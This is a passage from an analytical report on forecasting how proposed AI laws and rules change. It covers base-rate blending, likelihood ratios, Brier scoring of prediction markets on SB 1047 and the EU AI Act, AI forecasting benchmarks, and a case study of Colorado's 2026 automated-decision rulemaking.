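In the EU, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can each stop a proposal. In Canada, a minority government needs votes from other parties to pass a bill, and every bill must pass before the session ends. The Chinese, Indian and South Korean rules relied on laws already in force, so they needed no new vote in a legislature, but disagreement within the government could still change or delay them.

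The EU publishes the most between a proposal and the final rule. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) lists three Council compromise texts from January to March 2026, which outsiders could follow before comparing the formal positions of the Council and Parliament. The Council of the EU (2026) also released member states' written comments on one of the compromise texts. In China and India, outsiders usually see only one draft before the final rule, so they have to forecast all the changes at once.

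In the table, the months run from the first published draft to adoption, announced withdrawal or the end of the session.

| Proposal | First draft | Outcome | Months | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Apr. 2021 | Adopted, broadened | 38 | Added general-purpose models and more bans |
| EU: AI Liability Directive | Sept. 2022 | Withdrawn | 28 | Dropped entirely |
| EU: code of practice | Nov. 2024 | Final, mixed | 8 | Fewer commitments, but kept outside evaluation |
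| EU: Digital Omnibus on AI | Nov. 2025 | Adopted, stricter than proposed | 8 | Added bans, kept registration, fixed the delay |
| China: generative AI | Apr. 2023 | Final, narrowed | 3 | Exempted research, softened accuracy duty |
| China: facial recognition | Aug. 2023 | Final, narrowed | 19 | Raised registration threshold tenfold |
| India: AI labels | Oct. 2025 | Final, mixed | 4 | Cut label size, added three-hour removal |
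| South Korea: enforcement decree | Nov. 2025 | Final, main threshold unchanged | 2 | Delayed fines |
| Canada: AI and Data Act | June 2022 | Lapsed | 31 | Proposed amendments never adopted |

The EU has usable base rates for withdrawal and speed, but no one has measured how often Parliament and the Council narrow or broaden a proposal. For China, India, South Korea and Canada, there are no usable rates for any of these outcomes. All four Asian rules in the table became final, but the table leaves out abandoned drafts. Even a random sample of four successes would be compatible with a true finalization rate as low as 40 percent.

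## How is a forecast built, and how accurate are such forecasts?

Forecasters can turn base rates into a forecast with two short formulas. One combines a large set of past cases with a small one, and the other adjusts the result for evidence about the individual rule. Published results suggest that forecasters are fairly good at predicting whether a prominent AI bill will become law, at least shortly before the decision. But nobody seems to have published scored forecasts of how a proposed rule's text will change.

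### Writing a question that has one answer

A usable question specifies the text, the clause, the deadline and the source that will settle it. For the invented rule on hiring software, the question could be "Will a final rule published in the Federal Register by December 31, 2028 require employers with fewer than 100 staff to test hiring software for bias every year?" It should also specify that the answer is No if the agency publishes no final rule by then, so that someone who expects a withdrawal knows how to answer.

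Past questions about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, show how much a question's wording matters. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session* would have resolved to yes only if a "substantively similar" bill became law. Lesser changes wouldn't have affected the result, but a bill so gutted that it did essentially nothing would have counted as a failure. Traders therefore had to guess how the question's creator would judge a bill in between. Polymarket, where people bet real money, asked only whether the bill would become law by September 30, according to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. That question was easier to settle, but a much weaker law would have counted the same as the original.

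Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* could resolve Yes only if the bill became law with its shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", still in it. Legislators kept the clause, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so the market resolved No. A trader who bet Yes after correctly predicting that the clause would survive the legislature would have lost. It is better to estimate separately the probability that the bill will become law and the probability that the law will contain the clause if it does. If these are 40 and 70 percent, multiplying them gives a 28 percent probability of both.

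Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* is more carefully defined. People bet on whether Congress will override state AI laws, and a law counts even if it only penalizes states for regulating AI or overrides only some of their AI rules. Executive orders don't count, and neither do federal laws that override state rules only by implication. The author added the exclusion of executive orders in November 2025, after betting had begun. A forecaster who writes such definitions in advance can't later choose the reading that makes the forecast look best.

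### Combining a broad reference class with the few AI cases

The next step is to choose a broad reference class and a narrow one, and to combine them:

blended rate = (prior successes + observed successes) / (prior weight + observed cases).

The "prior" is the rate in the broad class. Its weight is the number of AI cases the forecaster thinks it is worth. Suppose the prior is the Interior Department's 88 percent finalization rate and its weight is 10, equivalent to 8.8 successes in 10 cases. Agencies finalized two of the five prominent federal AI proposals, or four of seven if the two less famous rules are included. With all seven, the blended rate is (8.8 + 4) / (10 + 7), or 75 percent.

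| Prior weight | With 2 of 5 AI proposals final | With 4 of 7 AI proposals final |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 64% |
| 5 | 64% | 70% |
| 10 | 72% | 75% |
| 20 | 78% | 80% |
| 50 | 84% | 84% |

The weight should be larger when finalization rates differ less between kinds of rules, because the broad class is then a better guide to AI rules. In the standard model behind the formula, the standard deviation of those rates is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) / (*w* + 1), where *p* is the prior rate and *w* its weight. With a prior of 88 percent, a weight of 10 implies a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and a weight of 50 implies about 5. Most of the finalization rates in the studies of US rules fall between 70 and 90 percent, so a weight of around 10 is reasonable.

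The forecast also depends on the choice of prior. Potter's lower rate of 75 percent, which probably suits contested rules better, gives a blended rate of 68 percent with the same weight and seven cases.

The formula treats the AI cases as independent, but all three failures followed the same change of president. Counting them as a single failure makes the AI record four successes in five cases and raises the blended rate from 75 to 85 percent. That is probably too high, since the SEC's rule was in trouble before the election. Still, the range from 68 to 85 percent fairly indicates how uncertain the starting point is.

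### Adjusting for evidence about the individual rule

A forecaster can then update the blended rate for evidence about the rule itself:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how often a sign appears before successes, divided by how often it appears before failures. Suppose a proposal has a 75 percent chance of becoming final, or odds of 3 to 1, and then draws heavy comment. If heavy comment appears before 30 percent of the proposals that become final and 60 percent of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Multiplying the odds by 0.5 lowers them to 1.5 to 1, or a 60 percent chance.

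Now suppose that trade associations also threaten to sue, and that this sign has the same ratio of 0.5. Multiplying by 0.5 again would cut the chance to 43 percent. But the two signs usually appear together, because the same costly clause attracts both comments and lawyers. The correct ratio depends on how often both signs appear:

| | Of 100 proposals that became final | Of 100 that did not |
|---|---|---|
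| Heavy comment | 30 | 60 |
| Threatened suit | 30 | 60 |
| Both | 24 | 54 |

In these invented figures, the ratio for both signs together is 24/54, or 0.44, which makes the chance 57 percent. Once the forecaster knows about the comments, the threat of a lawsuit lowers the chance by only 3 points. If the forecaster had treated the two signs as independent, the threat would have lowered it by 17 points.

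Forecasters can also count the same effect twice between steps. The AI cases in the blended rate are mostly controversial proposals, so their low finalization rate already reflects some of the effect of controversy. A forecaster who then applies the full penalty for heavy public comment counts that part twice. To avoid this, the forecaster can use a ratio closer to 1, or leave the contested AI cases out of the blend and adjust only for the signs.

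The debate over SB 1047 illustrates the choice between a base rate and evidence specific to the case. *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion from before the decision, starts from a base rate of about 15 percent for vetoes. Traders at the time put the chance near 50 percent. One participant thought it was about 80 percent and another about 60. They pointed to Newsom's national ambitions, an unusual statement against the bill by Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and seven No votes from Democratic legislators.

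Raising a forecast from 15 to 50 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 5.7, and raising it from 15 to 80 percent takes a ratio of 23. Three independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would justify the larger increase, since they multiply the odds by 27. But Pelosi's statement, the No votes and the governor's incentives were not independent, because all three partly reflected the technology industry's opposition. One participant instead rejected the 15 percent rate because the bill was far more controversial than most. That is the better argument, because a base rate for bills with strong opposition from the governor's own party would have needed a much smaller adjustment, although nobody in the discussion had such a rate.

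### Dividing the probability among dates and outcomes

The 57 percent is the chance that the rule ever becomes final. To estimate the chance that it does so by a deadline, the forecaster multiplies 57 percent by the share of final rules that are finished in that time. About 46 percent of the significant rules in the Cato Institute's sample took less than a year, which gives a 26 percent chance of a final rule within one year. Assuming that 80 percent finish within two years, the chance within two years is 46 percent.

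Deadlines also mean that a forecast should change when nothing happens. If *p* was the chance at the start, the event was equally likely at any time and it hasn't happened yet, then

chance now = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(time left / original time).

*Forecasted Questions*, from the research organization RAND's Forecasting Initiative, reports that on July 31, 2025, with 154 days left in the year, a group of forecasters gave a 56 percent chance that the United States would add new AI export controls that year. With 26 days left, the group gave 10 percent. If the daily chance of new controls stayed constant, the forecast would have fallen to 13 percent over that period, so the shorter time left could explain nearly all of the drop. That assumption is poor for rules with an election or a statutory deadline ahead, because agencies hurry before those dates.

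To forecast the direction of change, a forecaster can use the blending formula again, with one count for each outcome. Of the five contested US rules and laws on AI that became binding, three came out narrower, one broader and one mixed. With a prior that gives each of these outcomes one case, the estimates are 4/8 for narrowed, 2/8 for broadened and 2/8 for mixed or little changed. If agencies also formally withdraw half of the failed proposals within two years, 1,000 proposals like this one would divide as follows:

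| Status after two years | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Final and narrowed | 229 |
| Final and broadened | 114 |
| Final, mixed or little changed | 114 |
| Formally withdrawn | 214 |
| Still pending or silently abandoned | 329 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Every proposal falls into exactly one row, so the probabilities sum to 100 percent. Forecasters who estimate each outcome separately often end up with a total above 100 percent and then have to decide which estimate to lower. Narrowing is the most likely result for a rule that becomes final, but fewer than a quarter of all the proposals are narrowed and finalized within two years.

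### Scoring the result

The Brier score measures how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened. When a question has several possible outcomes, the forecaster subtracts 1 from the probability of the outcome that occurred and 0 from each of the others, squares the results and adds them up. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2.

Before Newsom decided on SB 1047, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* had a 17 percent chance that he would sign it, 77 percent that he would veto it and 6 percent that he would do neither, in which case it would become law. He vetoed it, so the score was

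0.17² + (0.77 − 1)² + 0.06² = 0.085.

A forecast that gave all three outcomes equal chances would have scored 0.67. One that used only the base rate, with 15 percent for a veto and 85 percent for a signature, would have scored 1.45.

A single score is weak evidence of skill. The five-outcome forecast for the hiring rule would score 0.77 if the rule were narrowed and 0.57 if it were still pending. Equal chances of 20 percent would score 0.80 in both cases, so even a well-built forecast can score only slightly better than equal chances on one rule. Forecasters need many results to judge skill, and they need to check which version of the score they are comparing. For yes-or-no questions, many people square only the gap between the forecast and the result for "yes", which gives half the score of the full sum over both outcomes.

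### The record on AI laws

A few public forecasts about AI laws can be checked against what happened. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quoted a former White House AI adviser who was about 75 percent confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September 2025. Newsom signed it on September 29 (California Governor's Office, 2025). Earlier that year, traders in Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025* put the chance of any AI safety law at 51 percent, and Manifold settled the question as Yes.

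In *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), Good Judgment Open asked whether the law would appear in the EU's official journal before May 25, 2024. The final forecast was a 16 percent chance, and the law was not published in time. In *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked a rare question about the law's content on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. The last forecast was 99 percent, and the answer was yes.

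| Event | Forecast | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 77% | Before his decision | Yes |
| Newsom signs SB 53 by the end of September 2025 | 75% | Nearly a year after the SB 1047 veto | Yes |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 51% | First half of 2025 | Yes |
| EU publishes the AI Act before May 25, 2024 | 16% | Close of the question | No |
| AI Act regulates foundation models | 99% | Close of the question | Yes |
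| EU announces a new AI Act agency before 2025 | 32% | Before 2025 | Yes |

The average Brier score across these six questions, counting only the "yes" side, is 0.14. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. More than half of the total error comes from the last row, Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, which had only five traders. Without that row, the average is 0.08. Six questions that somebody happened to ask are far too few to establish how accurate such forecasts are.

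The table also overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because some of the probabilities date from the end of a question, when much of the uncertainty had gone. A forecast from November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for foundation models, would be a much better test than the final 99 percent. *When will the EU pass the AI Act* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) has the same problem. Its final community forecast was May 30, 2024, nine days after the event on May 21, but the question had been open for more than two years, and the final error does not show how accurate the early forecasts were.

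Polymarket's last trades on SB 1047 priced a Yes share at a tenth of a cent, which implies a 0.1 percent chance. The market stayed open until September 30 in case legislators overrode Newsom's veto, so those trades probably took place after he announced it. The price is therefore not evidence that traders foresaw the veto.

Small markets can be badly wrong about executive action. In Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls*, six traders put the chance at 66 percent. Before the question closed, the Commerce Department decided not to enforce the rule but left its text in force, so the correct answer was debatable. Even so, a company that relied on the 66 percent estimate would have prepared for duties that the department did not enforce.

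Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025* resolved No. The provision, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, was part of a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, such a bill may contain only provisions that affect the budget. One trader argued that people betting on Yes had failed to appreciate this, and that the outcome depended on whether the Senate would in effect end the filibuster. Knowing the procedure was more useful in this case than any base rate for AI bills.

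The best documented forecast of the EU's delay to its high-risk rules came from a commentator, and no prediction market seems to have covered it. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, published by an association of privacy professionals, noted in early 2026 that drafts from both the Council and Parliament's committees set the same fixed dates. It said that under a "simplistic two-against-one rule" these dates "may" win over the Commission's floating date. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that they did. The rule is easy to apply to any EU proposal once both positions are public, but a forecast that says only "may" can't be scored for accuracy.

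Another unscored prediction was half right. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi rejected Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill covered too few models, and expected him to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the largest models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, supports thezvi's doubt about the stated reason but counts against the prediction.

### What bill-passage models can predict

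Statistical models have a much longer record than the markets, but they predict whether a bill will pass, not what it will contain. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) used nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 became law. Nay trained the model on earlier Congresses, used it to forecast every bill in the next one, and repeated this up to the Congress that ended in January 2015. This is a fair test because the model was never trained on the bills it was forecasting.

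Nay compared how well a bill's text and its context predicted its fate. A language model scored the text sentence by sentence, and the context included facts such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. Context alone predicted better than text alone when a bill was new, but text did better when the most recent version of each bill was used. Combining the two always worked best.

The advantage of newer text could come partly from the legislative process. A bill that committees have amended has already advanced further than most, and the amended text may reflect that progress. A forecaster assessing a newly introduced AI bill should therefore pay more attention to the sponsor and the majority than to the wording.

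Accuracy is a misleading measure for these models. Only 3.6 percent of the bills became law, so a model that always predicted failure would be right 96.4 percent of the time and have no value. Giving every bill a 3.6 percent chance would produce a Brier score of 0.035 on the "yes" side. Manifold's 77 percent forecast of the SB 1047 veto had a worse score, 0.053 on the same scale, but the veto was much harder to forecast. A score is informative only when compared with the base rate's score on the same questions.

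*How Predictable is Your State* (2018) applies the same mix of wording and context to state legislatures, where most AI bills start. It predicts floor action, meaning whether a bill gets out of committee and reaches the full chamber. This is an important step for AI bills, but a bill can still fail afterward or pass in a much weaker form. Neither model would have distinguished the version of SB 53 that required outside evaluators from the version Newsom signed.

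Newer language models could consider a bill's text and politics together, but they are difficult to test on old bills. *Large Language Models* (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether 10,000 randomly selected congressional bills would pass. One version of the prompt told the model to use only information from before the bill's introduction. This instruction can't remove what the model learned in training, which probably includes the outcomes of famous bills, so high accuracy on old bills may come from memory. The safest test uses bills decided after the model's training ended.

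### Can AI models forecast rule changes?

AI models have become strong general forecasters. In October 2025, the best models still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

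Metaculus has found the same trend by matching a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the table, a score of 0 would be a tie and a negative score means the bots lost.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
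| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer 2026 gap is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters were still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging the answers of many mediocre models is much worse than using a few good ones.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI agents were close to top human performance. He works with a company that builds such agents.

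Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices has to move with the market even when the market is overreacting. It also cites the professionals' "large margin" over bots on Metaculus, which was true in 2025 but not of the 2026 results. The objection about market prices is stronger. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Hardly any AI rules have a market, so a model that does well by starting from a good price would have nothing to start from.

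The questions in these contests also differ from questions about rulemaking. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as typical examples how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. All the spring questions concerned events due within five months, while the median significant rule takes 401 days from proposal to final text. A good score on contest questions is some evidence of skill at forecasting rulemaking, since both reward careful use of base rates, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can tell which clause an agency will rewrite.

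DOCKETBench, a benchmark that Spangher and colleagues built from their rulemaking dataset, is closer to this report's subject. A model reads a proposed rule and suggests how it should change, and its answers are compared with what real commenters wrote. The test covers 558 dockets, with 22,837 proposed provisions and 13,824 comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a point from a real comment. More than half were on the same topic as a real comment but made an argument that no commenter had made.

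The models also spread their comments too evenly, covering 78 to 99 percent of the provisions in a docket, while people commented on 46 percent and concentrated on a few. The models expressed too little opposition as well. GPT-5-mini opposed the proposal in 5 percent of its points, compared with 30 percent for people. A forecaster who uses such a model to predict the comments before the comment period opens would therefore underestimate the opposition and get little help finding the contested clauses. The models tested, which also included GPT-5 and two versions of Llama, are well behind those available in December 2026, so current ones may do better.

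DOCKETBench does not test forecasts of the final text. How many comments a model matches may not indicate how well it can predict which ones the agency will accept.

### The test that nobody has run

The data for a proper test already exist. The dataset behind DOCKETBench has both the proposed and the final text for 6,954 dockets, so a researcher could show forecasters only the proposal and the comments, ask for the probability that each provision survives, and score the answers. The forecasts would have to beat a baseline that assigns every provision the average survival rate of 57 percent, which would score about 0.245 on the "yes" side. To test an AI model, the researcher would have to use rules finalized after the model was trained, so that its training data could not contain the answers.

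Until somebody does this, forecasters have to build their own record. Suppose a forecaster gives many rules a 75 percent chance of becoming final, but only 60 percent of them do. It takes roughly 33 independent results to distinguish that forecaster from an accurate one, because with fewer, the 15-point gap is within two standard errors. Federal agencies publish too few AI rules to provide that many results soon, but forecasting other technical rules from the same agencies would provide them faster. Forecasting every clause of one AI rule would help much less than the number of clauses suggests, because a single agency decision can settle most of them.

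## What do these methods say about AI rules now pending?

Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on automated decisions on August 11, 2026, issued a revised draft on October 6 and adopted a final version on November 19. Because the drafts were public, readers can work out what a forecaster could have predicted at each stage. Several other AI measures were still pending in early December 2026. Those in Congress have little chance of becoming law soon, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

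### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, but no company ever had to comply with it. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* reports that by early 2026 the Act was due to take effect on June 30. xAI sued over the Act in April. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 9, according to the law firm Ogletree, and Governor Jared Polis signed it five days later.

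The replacement is much narrower. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that legislators dropped the duties to run a risk-management program, assess a system's impact and take reasonable care. Most of what remains is a duty to inform. A business must tell people before it uses a covered tool, explain any adverse outcome, let them correct wrong data and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. A forecaster asked in 2024 only whether Colorado would have an AI law in 2027 could have answered correctly without foreseeing these changes.

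Colorado's SB 26-189 covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. This means the software's output is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The law allowed the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to clarify what "materially influences" means. It also required him to issue rules on disclosures and consumer rights before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

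### Two tests for whether a score matters

The law firm Seyfarth called the meaning of "materially influences" the most important unresolved issue in the August proposal. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law set out two definitions and asked the public which to adopt.

Under the "trifling" test, an output is exempt only if its effect on the decision is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the "substantial factor" test, it may also be exempt if independent information played a significantly larger role. Suppose a manager decides whom to hire mainly from interviews but gives an AI score some weight. The score might be exempt under the substantial factor test but would not be under the trifling test, because a factor can matter less than others without being trivial.

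Under both versions, the state would presume that an output had materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person in question, the decision-maker had seen it (or it had screened what the decision-maker saw), and it was consistent with the outcome. The business could rebut the presumption with evidence. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, these three conditions fit most software that screens or ranks job applicants.

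### What business and consumer groups wanted

In July the technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked Colorado to tighten its threshold, citing California's narrower "substantially replace" test. Another, NetChoice, asked the state to exempt companies that already comply with a similar law, such as lenders that must explain why they refused credit. The August proposal partly met this request by letting those lenders add a few items to their existing notices.

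Consumer groups wanted the opposite. In July, the privacy organization EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the state to close loopholes in the law. In October, EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let businesses avoid responsibility.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, commented twice. In September, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that the proposed definitions were broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, gave the Chamber's response to the October draft. He supported the choice of the substantial factor test, but asked for these changes, among others:

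- Businesses would have at least twelve months to comply after the state published the final rules.
- The state would drop the "consistent with the outcome" condition and rely on whether the reviewer had looked at other evidence and had real authority.
- Businesses would disclose categories of data sources instead of naming each one.
- Human review would have to meet only the standard in the law, which is a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision.

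Crenshaw argued that the outcome condition confuses correlation with causation, since an expert who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would still fall under the presumption. He is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. But without a presumption, the state would have to prove what was in a manager's mind, which would allow the kind of evasion that worried the consumer groups.

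### How the text changed

The adopted text comes from *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a hiring newsletter that quotes the rules. The August text comes from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026).

| Issue | August proposal | October draft | Adopted in November |
|---|---|---|---|
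| Test for a trivial factor | Trifling or substantial factor | Substantial factor | Probably substantial factor |
| State presumes influence if | Decision-maker saw the output and it matched the outcome | Same | Decision-maker saw the output |
| Evidence that can rebut this | Depends on the test | Independent review, fixed cut-offs, other records from the time | Independent review with enough time, authority and expertise; a decision against the output |
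| Human review | No help from AI; finished in 45 days | Still stricter than the law, in the Chamber's view | No help from AI; finished in 45 days |
| Start | January 1, 2027 | Same, with a promise of lenient enforcement | January 1, 2027 |

The October draft narrowed the rules through the substantial factor test and a new statement that people cannot demand corrections to opinions, predictions or scores. But it also expanded them with a new requirement that a business that did not hold the relevant data itself give the person a list of every third party that did. The business would have 15 days to do so.

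The presumption seems to have changed the most after October. Staney quotes a version that applies when an output scores or ranks a person and the business reviews it before or during the decision. The adopted rules also include an example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at the AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, whether or not the manager agreed with them, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the other work.

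The Chamber asked the state to replace the outcome condition with a narrower test. If the state removed the condition without adding that test, it left business worse off, because the presumption now also covers decisions that contradict the software, though a business can use the contradiction as evidence in its favor. A researcher who coded only whether the agency had deleted the words the Chamber disliked would wrongly record a win for industry.

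The human review rules changed less. In August the state proposed that, where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. If the decision denied someone a basic need such as housing, the state would presume that a review was commercially reasonable unless the business proved otherwise. The adopted rules keep the ban on AI assistance and the deadlines of 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review.

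### What a forecaster could have predicted

The table gives this report's estimates for August 11, when the proposal appeared, and October 27, the day after the public hearing. Each estimate uses only what was known on its date, but all were made in December, after the results were known. Estimates for questions about the adopted text are conditional on the state adopting rules in time.

| Question | August 11 | October 27 | Result |
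|---|---|---|---|
| Will the attorney general adopt rules by December 31? | 85% | 95% | Yes |
| Will the revised draft use the substantial factor test? | 60% | Settled | Yes |
| Will the adopted rules presume influence when the decision-maker saw a score that matched the outcome? | 75% | 90% | Yes |
| Will they ban AI assistance in human review? | 55% | 65% | Yes |
| Will they keep the January 1 start? | 80% | 90% | Yes |

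The best-measured reference class for the date of adoption is federal. After 1975, the Interior Department finalized about 35 percent of its proposals within 200 days (88 percent ever became final, and 40 percent of those did so within 200 days). Colorado had only 142 days. A statutory deadline might double the odds, which gives 52 percent. That is still too low, because Colorado had already collected informal comments and scheduled a hearing, and the law was due to take effect even if the rules were inconvenient to write. Multiplying the odds by another five gives about 85 percent. The factor of five is a judgment, because no one has measured how often state agencies meet such deadlines. A forecaster who trusted the federal record more would have ended up closer to 52 percent.

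The estimated chance that the substantial factor test will be narrowed started at 50 percent, based on the record of contested US proposals on AI. Raising it to 60 percent seemed reasonable because California had narrowed its own definition under similar pressure. A higher figure would have been hard to defend because the notice did not indicate which test the state preferred.

The forecasts for the clauses started from 57 percent, the share of provisions in proposed federal rules that survive into the final rules. The presumption deserved a higher probability because it was central to both versions of the test. The ban on AI assistance was a detail that the state could drop without weakening the rest of the rule. The January 1 start date deserved the highest probability because the legislature had set that date for the law itself.

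By late October a forecaster had better evidence. The revised draft had come out 13 days after the state's September 23 deadline, a small sign of slippage with 12 weeks left. But it kept the presumption and the January 1 date. Instead of delaying the date, the attorney general promised in the cover letter to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the hearing still complained about the tight schedule and conflicts with existing laws. They had made the same complaint before the state kept the date, so it was weak evidence that the date would change.

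The five August forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.10 on the "yes" side. On the four questions still open in October, the average improved from 0.08 to 0.04. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

These scores would overstate the forecaster's skill even without the benefit of hindsight. Every answer was "yes", and most of the questions asked whether existing text would stay, so a forecaster who gave 90 percent to all of them would have scored 0.01. None of the questions covered the biggest late change. The October list could have included "Will the presumption also cover decisions that contradict the software?" If Staney's quotations reflect the whole clause, the answer was "yes", and a forecast of 10 percent would have raised the October average from 0.04 to 0.19. Forecasters can predict fairly well that a contested clause will survive and still miss a deletion of a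 few words that changes how many decisions it covers.

### Whether Colorado will enforce its law

On December 3, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. Under Colorado law, a rule takes effect 20 days after the state publishes its adopted text, or on a later date that the rule specifies. The state therefore has to publish by about December 12 for the rules to take effect on January 1. It adopted them with more than three weeks to spare, so the chance that they are in force on January 1 is about 93 percent. Readers can check the outcome in the Code of Colorado Regulations.

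Enforcement is much less certain. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to fix a violation. A court order in xAI's case also pauses enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported the pause in October, so adopting the rules did not end it.

The state would be free to enforce the law by March 31, 2027 if the judge ruled in its favor by March 17 and did not extend the block. If the chance of a ruling by March 17 is 45 percent and the chance that it favors the state is 60 percent, the chance of both is 27 percent. Neither the 45 nor the 60 percent comes from a measured rate. The court docket will show whether the state is free to enforce the law by March 31, and an agreement that ends the block earlier would count as "yes".

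A new attorney general will also take over in January after the November 2026 elections, because term limits prevented Weiser from running again. His office promised lenient enforcement in a policy statement, but as Crenshaw pointed out, such a statement does not bind future decisions. A company that wants to know how strictly Colorado will enforce the rules should give more weight to what the new attorney general says than to the October letter.

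Companies that operate in several states cannot safely ignore the rules while they wait. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, and that the two states' thresholds differ widely. The xAI order does not affect California.

### Forecasts for other pending measures

The table gives this report's estimates as of December 5, 2026. The estimates for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and EU measures assume that neither was already final on that date.

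| Measure | Outcome | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC statement on state AI laws | Adopted with about the same scope | July 31, 2027 | 38% |
| | Adopted, narrower | July 31, 2027 | 16% |
| | Adopted, broader | July 31, 2027 | 8% |
| | Still pending | July 31, 2027 | 34% |
| | Withdrawn | July 31, 2027 | 4% |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Congress passes at least one | January 3, 2027 | Under 1% |
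| | A federal law lets the government block the release of an AI model | December 31, 2027 | 5% |
| House draft on state AI laws | Congress passes it | January 3, 2027 | 2% |
| | A federal law bars states from regulating model development | December 31, 2027 | 5% |
| EU data omnibus | Adopted, with tighter limits on training AI with personal data than proposed | December 31, 2027 | 35% |
| | Adopted without tighter limits | December 31, 2027 | 20% |
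| | Still pending | December 31, 2027 | 42% |
| | Withdrawn | December 31, 2027 | 3% |

#### The FTC's policy statement

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. The commission proposed a policy statement on state AI laws in July 2026. Agencies use policy statements to explain how they read the law. Unlike a rule, such a statement is not binding, and it cannot cancel a state law unless a court agrees with the FTC's reading.

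No one has measured how often agencies finalize proposed policy statements, so the nearest reference class is significant federal rules, which have about a 35 percent chance of becoming final within a year. The chance is higher for this statement because the president ordered it, his party controls the commission, and the law does not require an agency to take or answer comments on a policy statement. Tripling the odds for these reasons gives a 62 percent chance.

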